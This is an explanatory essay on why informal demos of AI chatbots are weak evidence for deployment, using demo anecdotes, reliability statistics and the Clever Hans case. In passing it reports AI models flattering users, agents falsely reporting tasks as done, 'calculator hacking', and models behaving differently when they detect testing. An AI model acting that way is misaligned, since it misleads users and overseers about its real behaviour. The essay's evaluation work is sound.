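# How reliable are informal conversational demos as evidence for deploying AI systems?

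## What an informal demo is and what a deployment decision needs to know

An informal demo is a conversation with an AI system, without a fixed protocol, that someone uses to judge what the system can do. Executives, public officials, regulators and the release committees of AI companies all hold such conversations. They are often also the decision makers who choose whether an organisation buys, approves or releases the system. After that decision comes deployment, when the system goes into use with people who depend on its output.

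Current language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very capable, and people impressed by a demo often have good reason to be. But a decision maker who has seen a few good answers to questions somebody picked for the demo will find it hard to predict how the system will do with thousands of strangers.

### A biology exam and a question about a sick child

In the late summer of 2022, OpenAI's leaders brought an unreleased version of their language model GPT-4 to the home of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Gates had doubted that such models could do more than repeat text from their training data. He had therefore required the model to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American school pupils, on questions OpenAI had not specifically trained it to answer.

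In *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), Gates reports that the model then got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest mark. The people in the room then asked it, "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates does not quote the reply, but he calls it thoughtful and "probably better than most of us in the room would have given".

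The exam deserves much more weight than the question about the father. It came close to a structured evaluation, meaning a test for which someone fixes the tasks, scoring, sample size and pass mark before seeing any results. The questions came from an existing exam, most had a single right answer, and Gates had named the mark he wanted months earlier. He mentions no standard for judging the reply to the question about the father. A kind, well-phrased reply to a frightened parent can still leave out the symptoms that mean going to hospital that night, and technology executives are not well placed to notice the omission.

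On a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, Gates recalled that the model had got one question totally wrong and that the guests had at first doubted themselves: "because it was so good, we kept thinking, Oh, we must be wrong". The cause turned out to be a weakness in mathematics. Because this was an exam question, someone could check the answer. If the guests had deferred in the same way to a mistake in the advice for the father, they would have had no answer key to correct them.

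Even the scored part is unclear in some details. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates the evening to 24 August, whereas Gates writes September, and it names the grader as Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher who had won a medal at an international biology Olympiad. The two accounts of the grading may both be right if Voss marked the multiple-choice answers on the night and an outsider marked the essays. Who did the marking matters mainly for the essays, because a scorer who hopes the system will do well can mark them generously. The usual remedy is blinding, which means withholding information that could bias questioners or scorers, such as the right answer or which system they are testing. Neither account mentions blinding or a check that the exam questions were new to the model.

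Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also attended, and by October Microsoft was adding the technology to its online services. Metz and colleagues do not claim that the demo caused this, and Microsoft had already invested $3 billion in OpenAI, so the demo was at most one of several reasons for the decision. Gates drew the broad conclusion that this was the most important advance since the graphical user interface, and that has held up well. But a hospital deciding whether to let GPT-4 answer messages from parents would have learned very little from the demo.

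### Who picks the prompts and who judges

In a vendor's presentation, the seller normally picks the prompts and the buyer judges. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how they buy AI systems. In one city, about ten evaluators score the written proposals, then meet and invite the top three vendors to give a live demonstration. Across the cities, sales representatives shaped employees' ideas of benefits and harms through what the researchers call "pitch-like demos". One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give residents false information. When a vendor kept a system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it.

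A seller also has an advantage in elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that bring out what a system can do. A sales team has had weeks to find phrasings that work, and a resident with a problem has not. (Poor elicitation misleads in the other direction too: an official who types a vague question may write off a system that could have done the job.)

The paperwork that comes with a demo often does little to correct the impression the demo gives. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for a coalition of American state and local governments. Although the form asks for performance levels, 21 of the 39 reported no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number for it. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test data. For a buyer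 in that position, the live demo may be the most concrete evidence of performance available.

When an executive or official tries the chatbot, they both choose the prompts and judge the answers. This removes the seller's choice of material but introduces other problems. *Still Hellbent on Domination* (2025), an article by Steven Levy for WIRED, describes how Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, tried GPT-4 at another demo that summer. Teevan, who knew how to trip up language models, asked for a sentence about Microsoft in which every word began with G. The model's sentence contained the word "Microsoft". When she objected, its reply included an admission of the failure, a question about whether she had not wanted the sentence to be about Microsoft, and a version without the name. Teevan had not expected a model to perform like that for years, if not decades.

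That exchange became the high point of the conversation because the model recovered so impressively, but under a fixed scoring rule its first sentence would count as a failure. By objecting, she also signaled to the model that something was wrong with that sentence. This is a mild case of cueing, in which a questioner unintentionally gives away the expected answer. A user who had not spotted the error would not have objected and would have been left with the first sentence.

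A person trying out a system informally can learn more by deciding beforehand what it should find. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, said on a podcast with Bill Gates that he gives every new model the same kind of test. He describes an invented patient and proposes a list of diagnoses with two deliberate mistakes, and he mainly checks whether the model tells him he is wrong. In spring 2025, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the creativity of his list instead of correcting him.

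A developer's informal check before release is similar, except that specialists do it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking to each new model and judge whether its replies feel helpful, respectful and in keeping with the company's written principles. Many ordinary users also vibe-test models, meaning that they try their own prompts and judge the model by their impression of the answers. Testers can notice problems this way that metrics miss. Before an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal tests and user feedback looked good, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

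Some demos have the opposite aim of showing lawmakers a danger. The organisers choose the system and usually the scenario, and the audience judges. In September 2026 NCITE (2026), an American counterterrorism research centre, let members of Congress and their staff type questions into models without safeguards. A senior official endorsed the exercise with the words "Seeing is believing". The campaign group Center for AI Policy also put on an exhibition of risk demos for Congress, and said openly that it hoped to motivate legislation. A single success can be strong evidence that a system can do something harmful at all, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed. Lawmakers are also in much the same position as the guests at Gates's house when they have to tell a correct answer from one that only looks expert.

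### What the decision has to settle

Take an invented case. A city is considering a chatbot for benefit claims, which would tell residents what they may be entitled to, which documents they need and when to apply. An official types: "I lost my job last month and I have two children. What can I apply for?" The answer is clear, friendly and correct. Before the city opens the chatbot to the public, it needs to know rather more:

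- Can the system do the task at all?
- How often does it fail?
- On which questions does it fail, and for whom?
- How bad are the failures?
- Is it better than what it replaces?

The official's question helps with the first of these by giving evidence of capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. The next two concern reliability, which is how often the system succeeds across the inputs, users and repetitions it will meet in use. Residents will write in other languages, leave out the fact that decides the case, or ask about two programmes at once and get both names wrong. An average can hide poor results for some groups. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time overall might be right half the time for people with irregular earnings, who may have the most need to ask.

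The severity of an error is separate from its frequency. If the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, someone makes a wasted trip. If it tells an eligible mother that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and the city may never hear about it, since people rarely complain about money they do not know they were owed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves harm out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason. A system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

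The decision also depends on how the chatbot compares with the service people have now. Gates argued on the podcast that AI medical advice would be a great gain in parts of Africa where most people never see a doctor, because "you're comparing it to nothing". The city already has a helpline, perhaps with a long queue and staff who make mistakes. Depending on how good the helpline is, even a mediocre chatbot might improve on it, or a good one might fail to. The demo provides no evidence about this, because nobody asked the helpline the same questions that afternoon.

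Officials will also want to know whether the chatbot understands the rules. For this purpose, understanding a concept can mean being able to apply it correctly in new cases, not just talk about it well. Suppose the city defines a household as the people who buy and prepare food together, and the chatbot recites this perfectly when an official asks, "What counts as a household?" A resident then writes that her brother sleeps on the sofa and cooks for himself, and the chatbot wrongly adds his wages to the household's income. The official's question would not have revealed this problem, because it tests only whether the chatbot can state the definition.

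Validity is how well a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it, and even a carefully scored test can lack it. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said in the same podcast that the American medical licensing exam is a great test of people but a poor test of an AI, because its questions are the wrong ones for that purpose. The city would have the same problem if it gave the chatbot its caseworkers' exam. It can probably assume that a person who passes will notice when a caller has mixed up two programmes, but it would have to check whether the chatbot does. Validity also suffers if a model detects that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently than it would with residents.

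The British government has built a chatbot much like the imaginary one, and its experience suggests how much the city would still need to find out after a demo. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), nearly 70% of the people who used a 2023 prototype said they found it useful, even though the same early testing exposed problems with accuracy and safety. The team then wrote down six criteria, including whether answers stick to the government's published text and whether the system correctly handles questions outside its scope. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that, for one pilot, the team ran 99 usability sessions of five timed tasks each, asked 15 people to keep diaries and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand.

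The service then opened without publicity to users of the government's app, and more than 7,800 people used it in the following weeks, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). This was close to a field trial, which measures results when real users work with the system, ideally against a comparison group. After the public launch in May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group ran its own tests. It found that the chatbot helped point people to the right information but might still be limited in accuracy, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports.

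### Why language models make this harder

Buyers of ordinary software can learn a fair amount from a demo. If a booking system saves one appointment correctly, the same code will run for the next one. Johnson and colleagues found that city reviewers carry this assumption over to AI, checking security, usability and compatibility but seldom asking whether the system does what it is supposed to do.

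The assumption is weak for a language model, partly because one system serves many different tasks. A model that explains a benefit rule can also translate a letter or work out a payment, and doing the first well is limited evidence that it will do the others well. It can also answer the same question differently on a second run, or when the wording changes in a way no human clerk would notice.

Rabanser and colleagues quantify both kinds of variation. For consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A benefits question that the chatbot gets right ten times out of ten scores 1, eight out of ten scores 0.36, and five out of ten scores 0. A question it gets wrong every time also scores 1 because, by design, the measure does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so the city would also need the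 success rate. For sensitivity to wording, they divide accuracy on rephrased questions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. If the chatbot answered 90% of questions correctly in officials' wording and 72% in residents' wording, it would score 0.8.

The study applied twelve measures of reliability to 15 models released over 24 months, using two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose clearly over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Newer models have come out since, and the gap may have narrowed. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer reliability from capability, as people do when they see one excellent answer and expect a thousand more like it.

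Fluency makes that step feel safe. When a caseworker hesitates and leafs through the manual, the caller can tell that the answer may be unreliable. A language model can state the wrong deadline as smoothly and politely as the right one, so the wording offers little help in telling them apart. People also tend to read more understanding into a program's words than the program has, which is called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. The official who typed the question about the lost job could check the answer because she already knew the rules. Most of the residents who use the chatbot won't be able to do that, since they will be asking about rules they don't know.

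## What a few good answers can and cannot prove

The city's chatbot correctly answered the official's question about the lost job, which shows only that it can answer such a question, just as a wrong answer would have shown only that it can make a mistake. Neither result would show how often the chatbot is right, because a chatbot that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time can both give one correct answer.

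The same goes for demos that show Congress a model's dangers. Sometimes a regulator only needs proof that a model can help with a weapon, since one success by the wrong person could be a disaster. But a regulator can't learn from one successful demo how many would-be attackers the model would help, and one refusal is weak evidence that the model always refuses.

### How much a clean run rules out

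Suppose the official asks 20 questions and every answer is correct. Call the chatbot's true failure rate p. The chatbot gets any one question right with probability 1 − p, so it gets n independent questions right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 this is 13.9%. A chatbot that fails on about one question in seven has roughly a 5% chance of getting through 20 questions without a mistake. The chance is smaller at higher failure rates, which statisticians conventionally treat as ruled out "with 95% confidence".

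Hanley and Lippman-Hand offered a shortcut in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For longer runs, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Correct answers in a row | Highest failure rate left open | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

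Surgeons have made the mistake this rule guards against. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation "the method of choice" based on a single series.

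GPT-4 answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on the biology exam. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, and that estimate applies only to questions like the ones in that exam.

### What the formula assumes

The bound holds if the questions are a random sample of those the system will receive in use, the trials are independent, and someone scores every answer correctly. Demos usually break all of these conditions, so 20 good answers in a demo don't support even a 14% upper bound on the failure rate.

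Demo questions come from whatever the seller has prepared or the official happens to think of, rather than being drawn at random, and success can vary widely with the subject. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, on 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of the retail tasks but only 8% of the car insurance tasks, so an insurer who had watched it handle a few retail orders would have been badly misled. The newer Claude Opus 5 had more even results, but still ranged from 81% on retail to 50% on travel bookings.

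A developer with enough users can sample conversations at random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted the replies that showed misbehaviour and compared the results with how often the model misbehaved once it was in use. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, they also compared the method with a set of prompts that OpenAI had kept because they had made models misbehave before. On this content, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the kept prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. People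 who stage demos of danger also choose prompts to provoke failures, so their prompts are probably about as poor a guide to how often failures occur.

Missed mistakes also raise the upper bound on the failure rate. If the official notices only half of the chatbot's mistakes, the bound after 20 apparently clean answers is 28% instead of 14%. An agent can also make mistakes that don't show up in the conversation. Li and colleagues checked the database after each task and found that some agents had updated the wrong record while reporting that the job was done. Someone watching only the chat would have scored those tasks as successes.

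### Picking the good ones

Take a system that succeeds 30% of the time. A salesperson tries it 20 times in private and wants five good answers for the presentation. The chance of getting at least five is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k), summed over k = 0 to 4,

which is about 0.76. So three times out of four the salesperson can show five good answers in a row from a system that usually fails. No answer has to be fake. The audience could undo most of the damage by asking how many tries there were, since five out of 20 is a fair hint that the rate is somewhere near 30%.

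The same arithmetic applies to a campaigner with a trick that gets past a model's safeguards 1% of the time. After 300 tries, the campaigner has a 95% chance of at least one success to show a committee. That success is good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but the committee also needs to know that the campaigner tried 300 times.

Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, so their results show how much this kind of selection can exaggerate a real system's reliability. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded on 52% of attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% of them all 20 times. A vendor willing to make repeated attempts could therefore record a successful demo of almost any task in the set.

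Selection can happen without any intent to deceive. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on repeated runs of tasks that already had one saved result in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The repeats tended to go worse when the saved run was a success and better when it was a failure. Anyone who remembers a system by its most striking answer should likewise expect later answers to be worse if that answer was good, and better if it was bad. Screenshots of chatbots failing at simple sums are no more representative than screenshots of brilliant answers, because people share both for being striking.

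### Turns, steps and volume

Twenty turns of one chat provide much less evidence than 20 separate chats, because the user tends to stay on one subject, the model can reuse what it has already worked out, and the user's reactions steer it. Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered observations like these. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two turns, n turns are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent trials. If ρ is 0.2, a modest value made up for illustration, 20 turns are worth about four trials. Four trials without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 53%.

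Adding turns to a conversation can also make results worse. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests AI agents on diagnosing faults, cites earlier work by Laban and colleagues, who found that spreading a task over several turns mainly reduces reliability. An official who types a complete question may therefore see better results than a resident who mentions the second child only in the fourth message.

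Errors also compound when a task has several steps that must all go right. If a chatbot fills in a claim in 20 steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting the whole claim right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for a system that notices and repairs its mistakes. In Li and colleagues' study, though, about 80% of failures, averaged over the models, came from agents that did not recover from problems such as a tool error or an unsuccessful search. Some of these agents carried on as if the step had worked.

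Models are less reliable on longer tasks in practice. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports, from 23,392 test runs, that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks become more complex, and it counts length as part of complexity. Length is only part of the explanation, because models failed more often at the car insurance tasks in Li and colleagues' set than at the booking tasks, which needed about twice as many actions.

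The number of users also matters. A system with a 1% failure rate gets through a 20-question demo without a mistake 82% of the time, but over 100,000 conversations it fails about 1,000 times. The city might accept that many wrong opening hours, but probably not that many eligible families being told they don't qualify.

A demo is very unlikely to reveal rarer failures. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 showed a misbehaviour they call "calculator hacking" in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. Someone who read 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 90% chance of seeing none. Their own method, which used far more data, had predicted fewer than two per 100,000, so even a careful estimate can be far too low. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a more alarming case, in which a model looks safe in a small beta test but reveals dangerous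 information when it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolate from the worst queries, which let them forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. A demo in which every answer looked fine provides no such estimates to extrapolate from.

### How far a good demo should move a decision maker

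Decision makers have some opinion of a system before they see it, and the demo should change that opinion by a certain amount. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that the city thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is fit for deployment. Suppose also that fit systems give a good demo 95% of the time and unfit ones 70% of the time, because demo questions tend to be easy. After a good demo, the probability that the chatbot is fit is

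(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58.

The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is general. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often fit systems give good demos than unfit ones, here 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36 times. An hour of delightful answers is weak evidence if an unfit system would be nearly as likely to give them.

On the same figures, a bad demo is far more informative than a good one. Unfit systems give a bad demo 30% of the time and fit ones 5% of the time, so the city's 50% estimate that its system is fit should drop to about 14%. This suggests using the demo to ask questions that an unfit system would probably get wrong. If only 20% of unfit systems could answer them well, a good demo would raise the 50% to about 83%. Peter Lee's invented patient, with two mistakes planted in the diagnosis, is a question of this type. The rule also explains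 why a single confirmed success proves that a system can do a task, since a system that can't do it has no chance of succeeding.

Prior knowledge can justify a stronger conclusion than the results alone. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) criticise the 3/n rule for ignoring it. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance used in scans, and none has a serious reaction. Under the rule, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But under the paper's assumptions, a doctor who already thought the new agent was probably about as safe as the old one would end up 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

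For an AI buyer, the closest thing to the old agent is the previous version of the same system. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and found that assuming the previous model's rates would continue predicted the new rates about as well overall as their simulation did. Yet 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that a new version can behave differently in ways that matter. A good record of the old version gives a buyer much more information than the demo can add. Without that record, the buyer has to rely on a prior that is close to guesswork, and 20 clean answers are too little evidence to override it.

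### How consistent current models are

All this matters partly because today's best models, though now very good at simple questions, still don't give the same correct answer every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

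On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. All five got every family right at least once, so their problem was unreliability, which a demo would almost certainly have missed.

These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The set therefore leans towards known weak spots. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a benefits chatbot that handles only text would avoid most of those errors.

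Agents do worse because their tasks are longer. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate in Li and colleagues' study, at 67% of attempts, and completed 48% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, a 67% success rate would have produced almost no perfect runs of 20. So the model must succeed reliably on about half of the tasks and fail often or always on much of the rest. Repeating one task in a demo would show which kind it is, but very little about the other tasks.

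An average success rate also may not show how repeatable a system's results are. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) evaluates 12 models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each task. In 31% of model-task pairs, the runs included both successes and failures. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash had almost identical success rates of about 59%, but qwen3.7-max completed 51% of the tasks on all three runs, while gemini-3.5-flash completed 43%.

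The evidence is mixed on how much better models improve reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains overall, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, switching from a weaker model to a stronger one raised the share of cases solved in at least one of three runs by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved in only some runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model's main advantage on that task was consistency, which a single successful demo cannot show.

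### The same question in other words

A demo normally tests one phrasing of each question, but residents will use thousands. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models. They removed the models' usual randomness so that any difference came from the wording. Answers to up to 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong, but gains on some questions offset losses on others, so overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points.

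Those 13 models, among them GPT-4.1 and several from the Qwen 3 family, are now old. Rabanser and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found modest improvement among the latest ones. The models coped well with simulated technical faults but could still go wrong when an instruction was rephrased. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable effect of rewording when four models were asked which of two things to protect first, such as a watercolour or a dog in the rain. That result concerns overall rates, though, and Faghih and colleagues' findings show that these can hold steady while individual answers change.

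Repeating the same question does not solve the problem. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that picked genes from a set of experimental data. Each prompt gave very stable results when the researchers repeated it, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different selections. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been reasonable. An official who types the question about the lost job five times and gets five correct answers has tested only one wording, and a resident might word it differently, such as "got laid off, 2 kids, what now".

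## Clever Hans: controlled tests of a convincing performer

Asking more questions, or rewording them, does not help if the questioner is giving away the answers. In the classic case, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans daily in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. He had spent four years giving Hans school lessons with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots.

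Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot or moving his head. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) lists the horse's apparent accomplishments. Asked to add two fifths and a half, Hans tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, spelled words using a numbered table of letters and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14, and the zoologist Karl Möbius said in a newspaper that he could count and do arithmetic.

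These observers had reason to be convinced. Von Osten charged no fee and let visitors walk up to the horse. Hans also answered other people when his owner was away. One of them, Schillings, who had travelled in Africa, arrived as a sceptic and was getting regular answers within a week. A professional trainer searched hard for a signal and gave up.

The most important clue was that Hans tended to answer wrongly when the questioner did not know the answer. His admirers noticed this but explained it away as character, saying that the horse sensed the questioner's ignorance, lost respect and played jokes.

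### What the commission ruled out

In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and two professors, met to decide whether anyone was using tricks, meaning intentional signals. During the tests, one member watched von Osten's eyes, another his right hand and so on. The circus manager, Paul Busch, watched his behaviour as a whole, and nobody in the group noticed a signal.

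Their report ruled out tricks and concluded that the case deserved serious investigation. It also ruled out "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar", but not unfamiliar ones. It took no position on whether Hans could think, although many readers believed it had.

An honest questioner can give signals without knowing it, so clearing von Osten of fraud did not show where the answers came from. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist on the commission, admits in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he did not expect the signals to be movements, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that Busch had missed. He thought any signals might be something like a faint nasal whisper.

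The commission tried to keep some answers from von Osten. In five tests, Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten then came in and asked for a calculation using it. Hans mostly tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that bystanders who remembered the number might have given it away. If so, keeping the answer from the questioner alone was not enough.

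### Questions nobody present could answer

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the main experiments that October and November. He mixed trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. To test reading, he showed Hans cards that no person present could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, tiredness or stubbornness could not explain the horse's failures.

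| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In one series, Hans tapped 14 when shown a card with an 8 that von Osten, the questioner, could not see, then tapped 8 once von Osten could see it. Hans gave a few correct answers when the questioner did not know them. Pfungst attributed most of these to chance, but Hans got four calendar dates right because his keeper, who knew them, was standing nearby. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, both the keeper and the horse failed.

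Hans evidently needed someone who knew the answer, but Pfungst still had to find out how the answer reached him. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his silent inner speech, and tried to prove it with an experiment. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 trials where von Osten supposedly blocked the sound, for instance with ear-muffs, and every answer right in 28 trials where he let the sound through. However, von Osten knew which result he expected on each trial. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked. He did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even silently. Von Osten's expectations had probably produced his results, which is a reason to blind the person running a test as well as the person asking the questions.

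Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. He fitted the horse with blinders 15 centimetres square and stood where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans struggled to see him anyway, so Pfungst recorded a separate category for trials in which he could not tell whether Hans had seen him. His earlier blinders were smaller and stuck out from the horse's head because von Osten had cut the straps.

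| Blinders | Questioner not seen | Questioner seen | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6% of 35 correct | 89% of 56 correct | 18% of 11 correct |
| Small | 24% of 25 correct | 82% of 44 correct | 72% of 39 correct |

The trials with large blinders clearly indicate that Hans needed to see the questioner. The result with small blinders depends on how one counts the 39 trials in which it was undecided whether he had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted such trials as "not seen", which raises the success rate for an unseen questioner from 24% to about 53%. That is far above chance for a horse that had to tap out numbers, and it would have suggested that Hans did not need to see anyone. But his 72% success rate in the undecided trials suggests that he had usually managed to peer round the edge of the blinders.

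Other people could honestly say they had tested Hans with his view blocked, but they drew the wrong conclusion from weak controls like these. Schillings got 50% correct answers with the small blinders. A general reported in a newspaper that Hans had answered correctly with his right eye covered, but the cover was probably a bolster that Pfungst had found unreliable. Days after Stumpf published the final results in December, another newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly in blinders.

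### The movement that gave the answer

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and body very slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then realised that he had been making the same movements.

This also explained some of the horse's more impressive habits. Hans tapped faster the further his questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further for large numbers. Observers had admired the faster tapping because Hans seemed to be saving time. If the upward jerk came a moment late, Hans could still pull back his foot in mid-air, which looked like a pupil catching a mistake.

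Pfungst confirmed the explanation by controlling Hans's answers with his own movements. When he bent forward, Hans began tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not anyone had asked a question. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When asked for three plus four, Hans tapped 14 because Pfungst did not move until the 14th tap. When Pfungst suppressed the movements, Hans stopped answering correctly.

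Pfungst also took the horse's part in a laboratory. Each of 25 people concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched for the signal to stop. All but two made the telltale movement, which was usually smaller than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was looking for. Even spectators who knew about the movements went back to the courtyard and reported seeing none. Von Osten was furious with the horse when it failed the first tests with blinders, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as before.

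Demonstrations of this kind continued after Pfungst's book. *The Elberfeld Horses* (Vezzani, 2013) describes how the jeweller Karl Krall inherited Hans and trained other horses that appeared to calculate roots. Krall refused Pfungst's three requests to test them. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck, apparently alone with the horses, drew three cards without looking at them and reported that the horses tapped the correct sum. But in 1913 a conjurer found that one horse, Muhamed, stopped answering correctly when it could not see the groom. The groom had been signalling on purpose and could do so from outside the stable. Using a questioner who didn't know the answer was therefore not a sufficient control, because someone else may have known it.

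Keeping the answer from everyone who could pass it on is a form of blinding. Vezzani credits Pfungst's discovery with changing many experiments in which researchers interact with animal or human subjects.

### Facilitated communication

Decades later, a similar mistake seriously harmed people. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley, a teacher in Melbourne, developed the method in the 1970s. Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University, brought it to the United States after observing 21 people at her centre for four weeks.

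In Skeptic, Gina Green, then research director of an autism centre, quotes Biklen as saying that informal signs of authorship were "strong enough, in my view, to justify the continuing assumption of its validity". Small controlled tests in Australia had already suggested in 1989 that the facilitators were writing most of the messages. But the method was very persuasive to watch. Education Week (1992) describes a demonstration in which Bernard, who did not speak, typed an unsolicited message to a visitor saying he hoped he could be of service.

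Thousands of people began using the method, according to the 1993 Frontline documentary *Prisoners of Silence*. Green reports that schools placed scores of children in regular classes, where they did grade-level work with a facilitator's help. Carers also relied on typed messages to decide where disabled adults should live and what medical treatment they should have.

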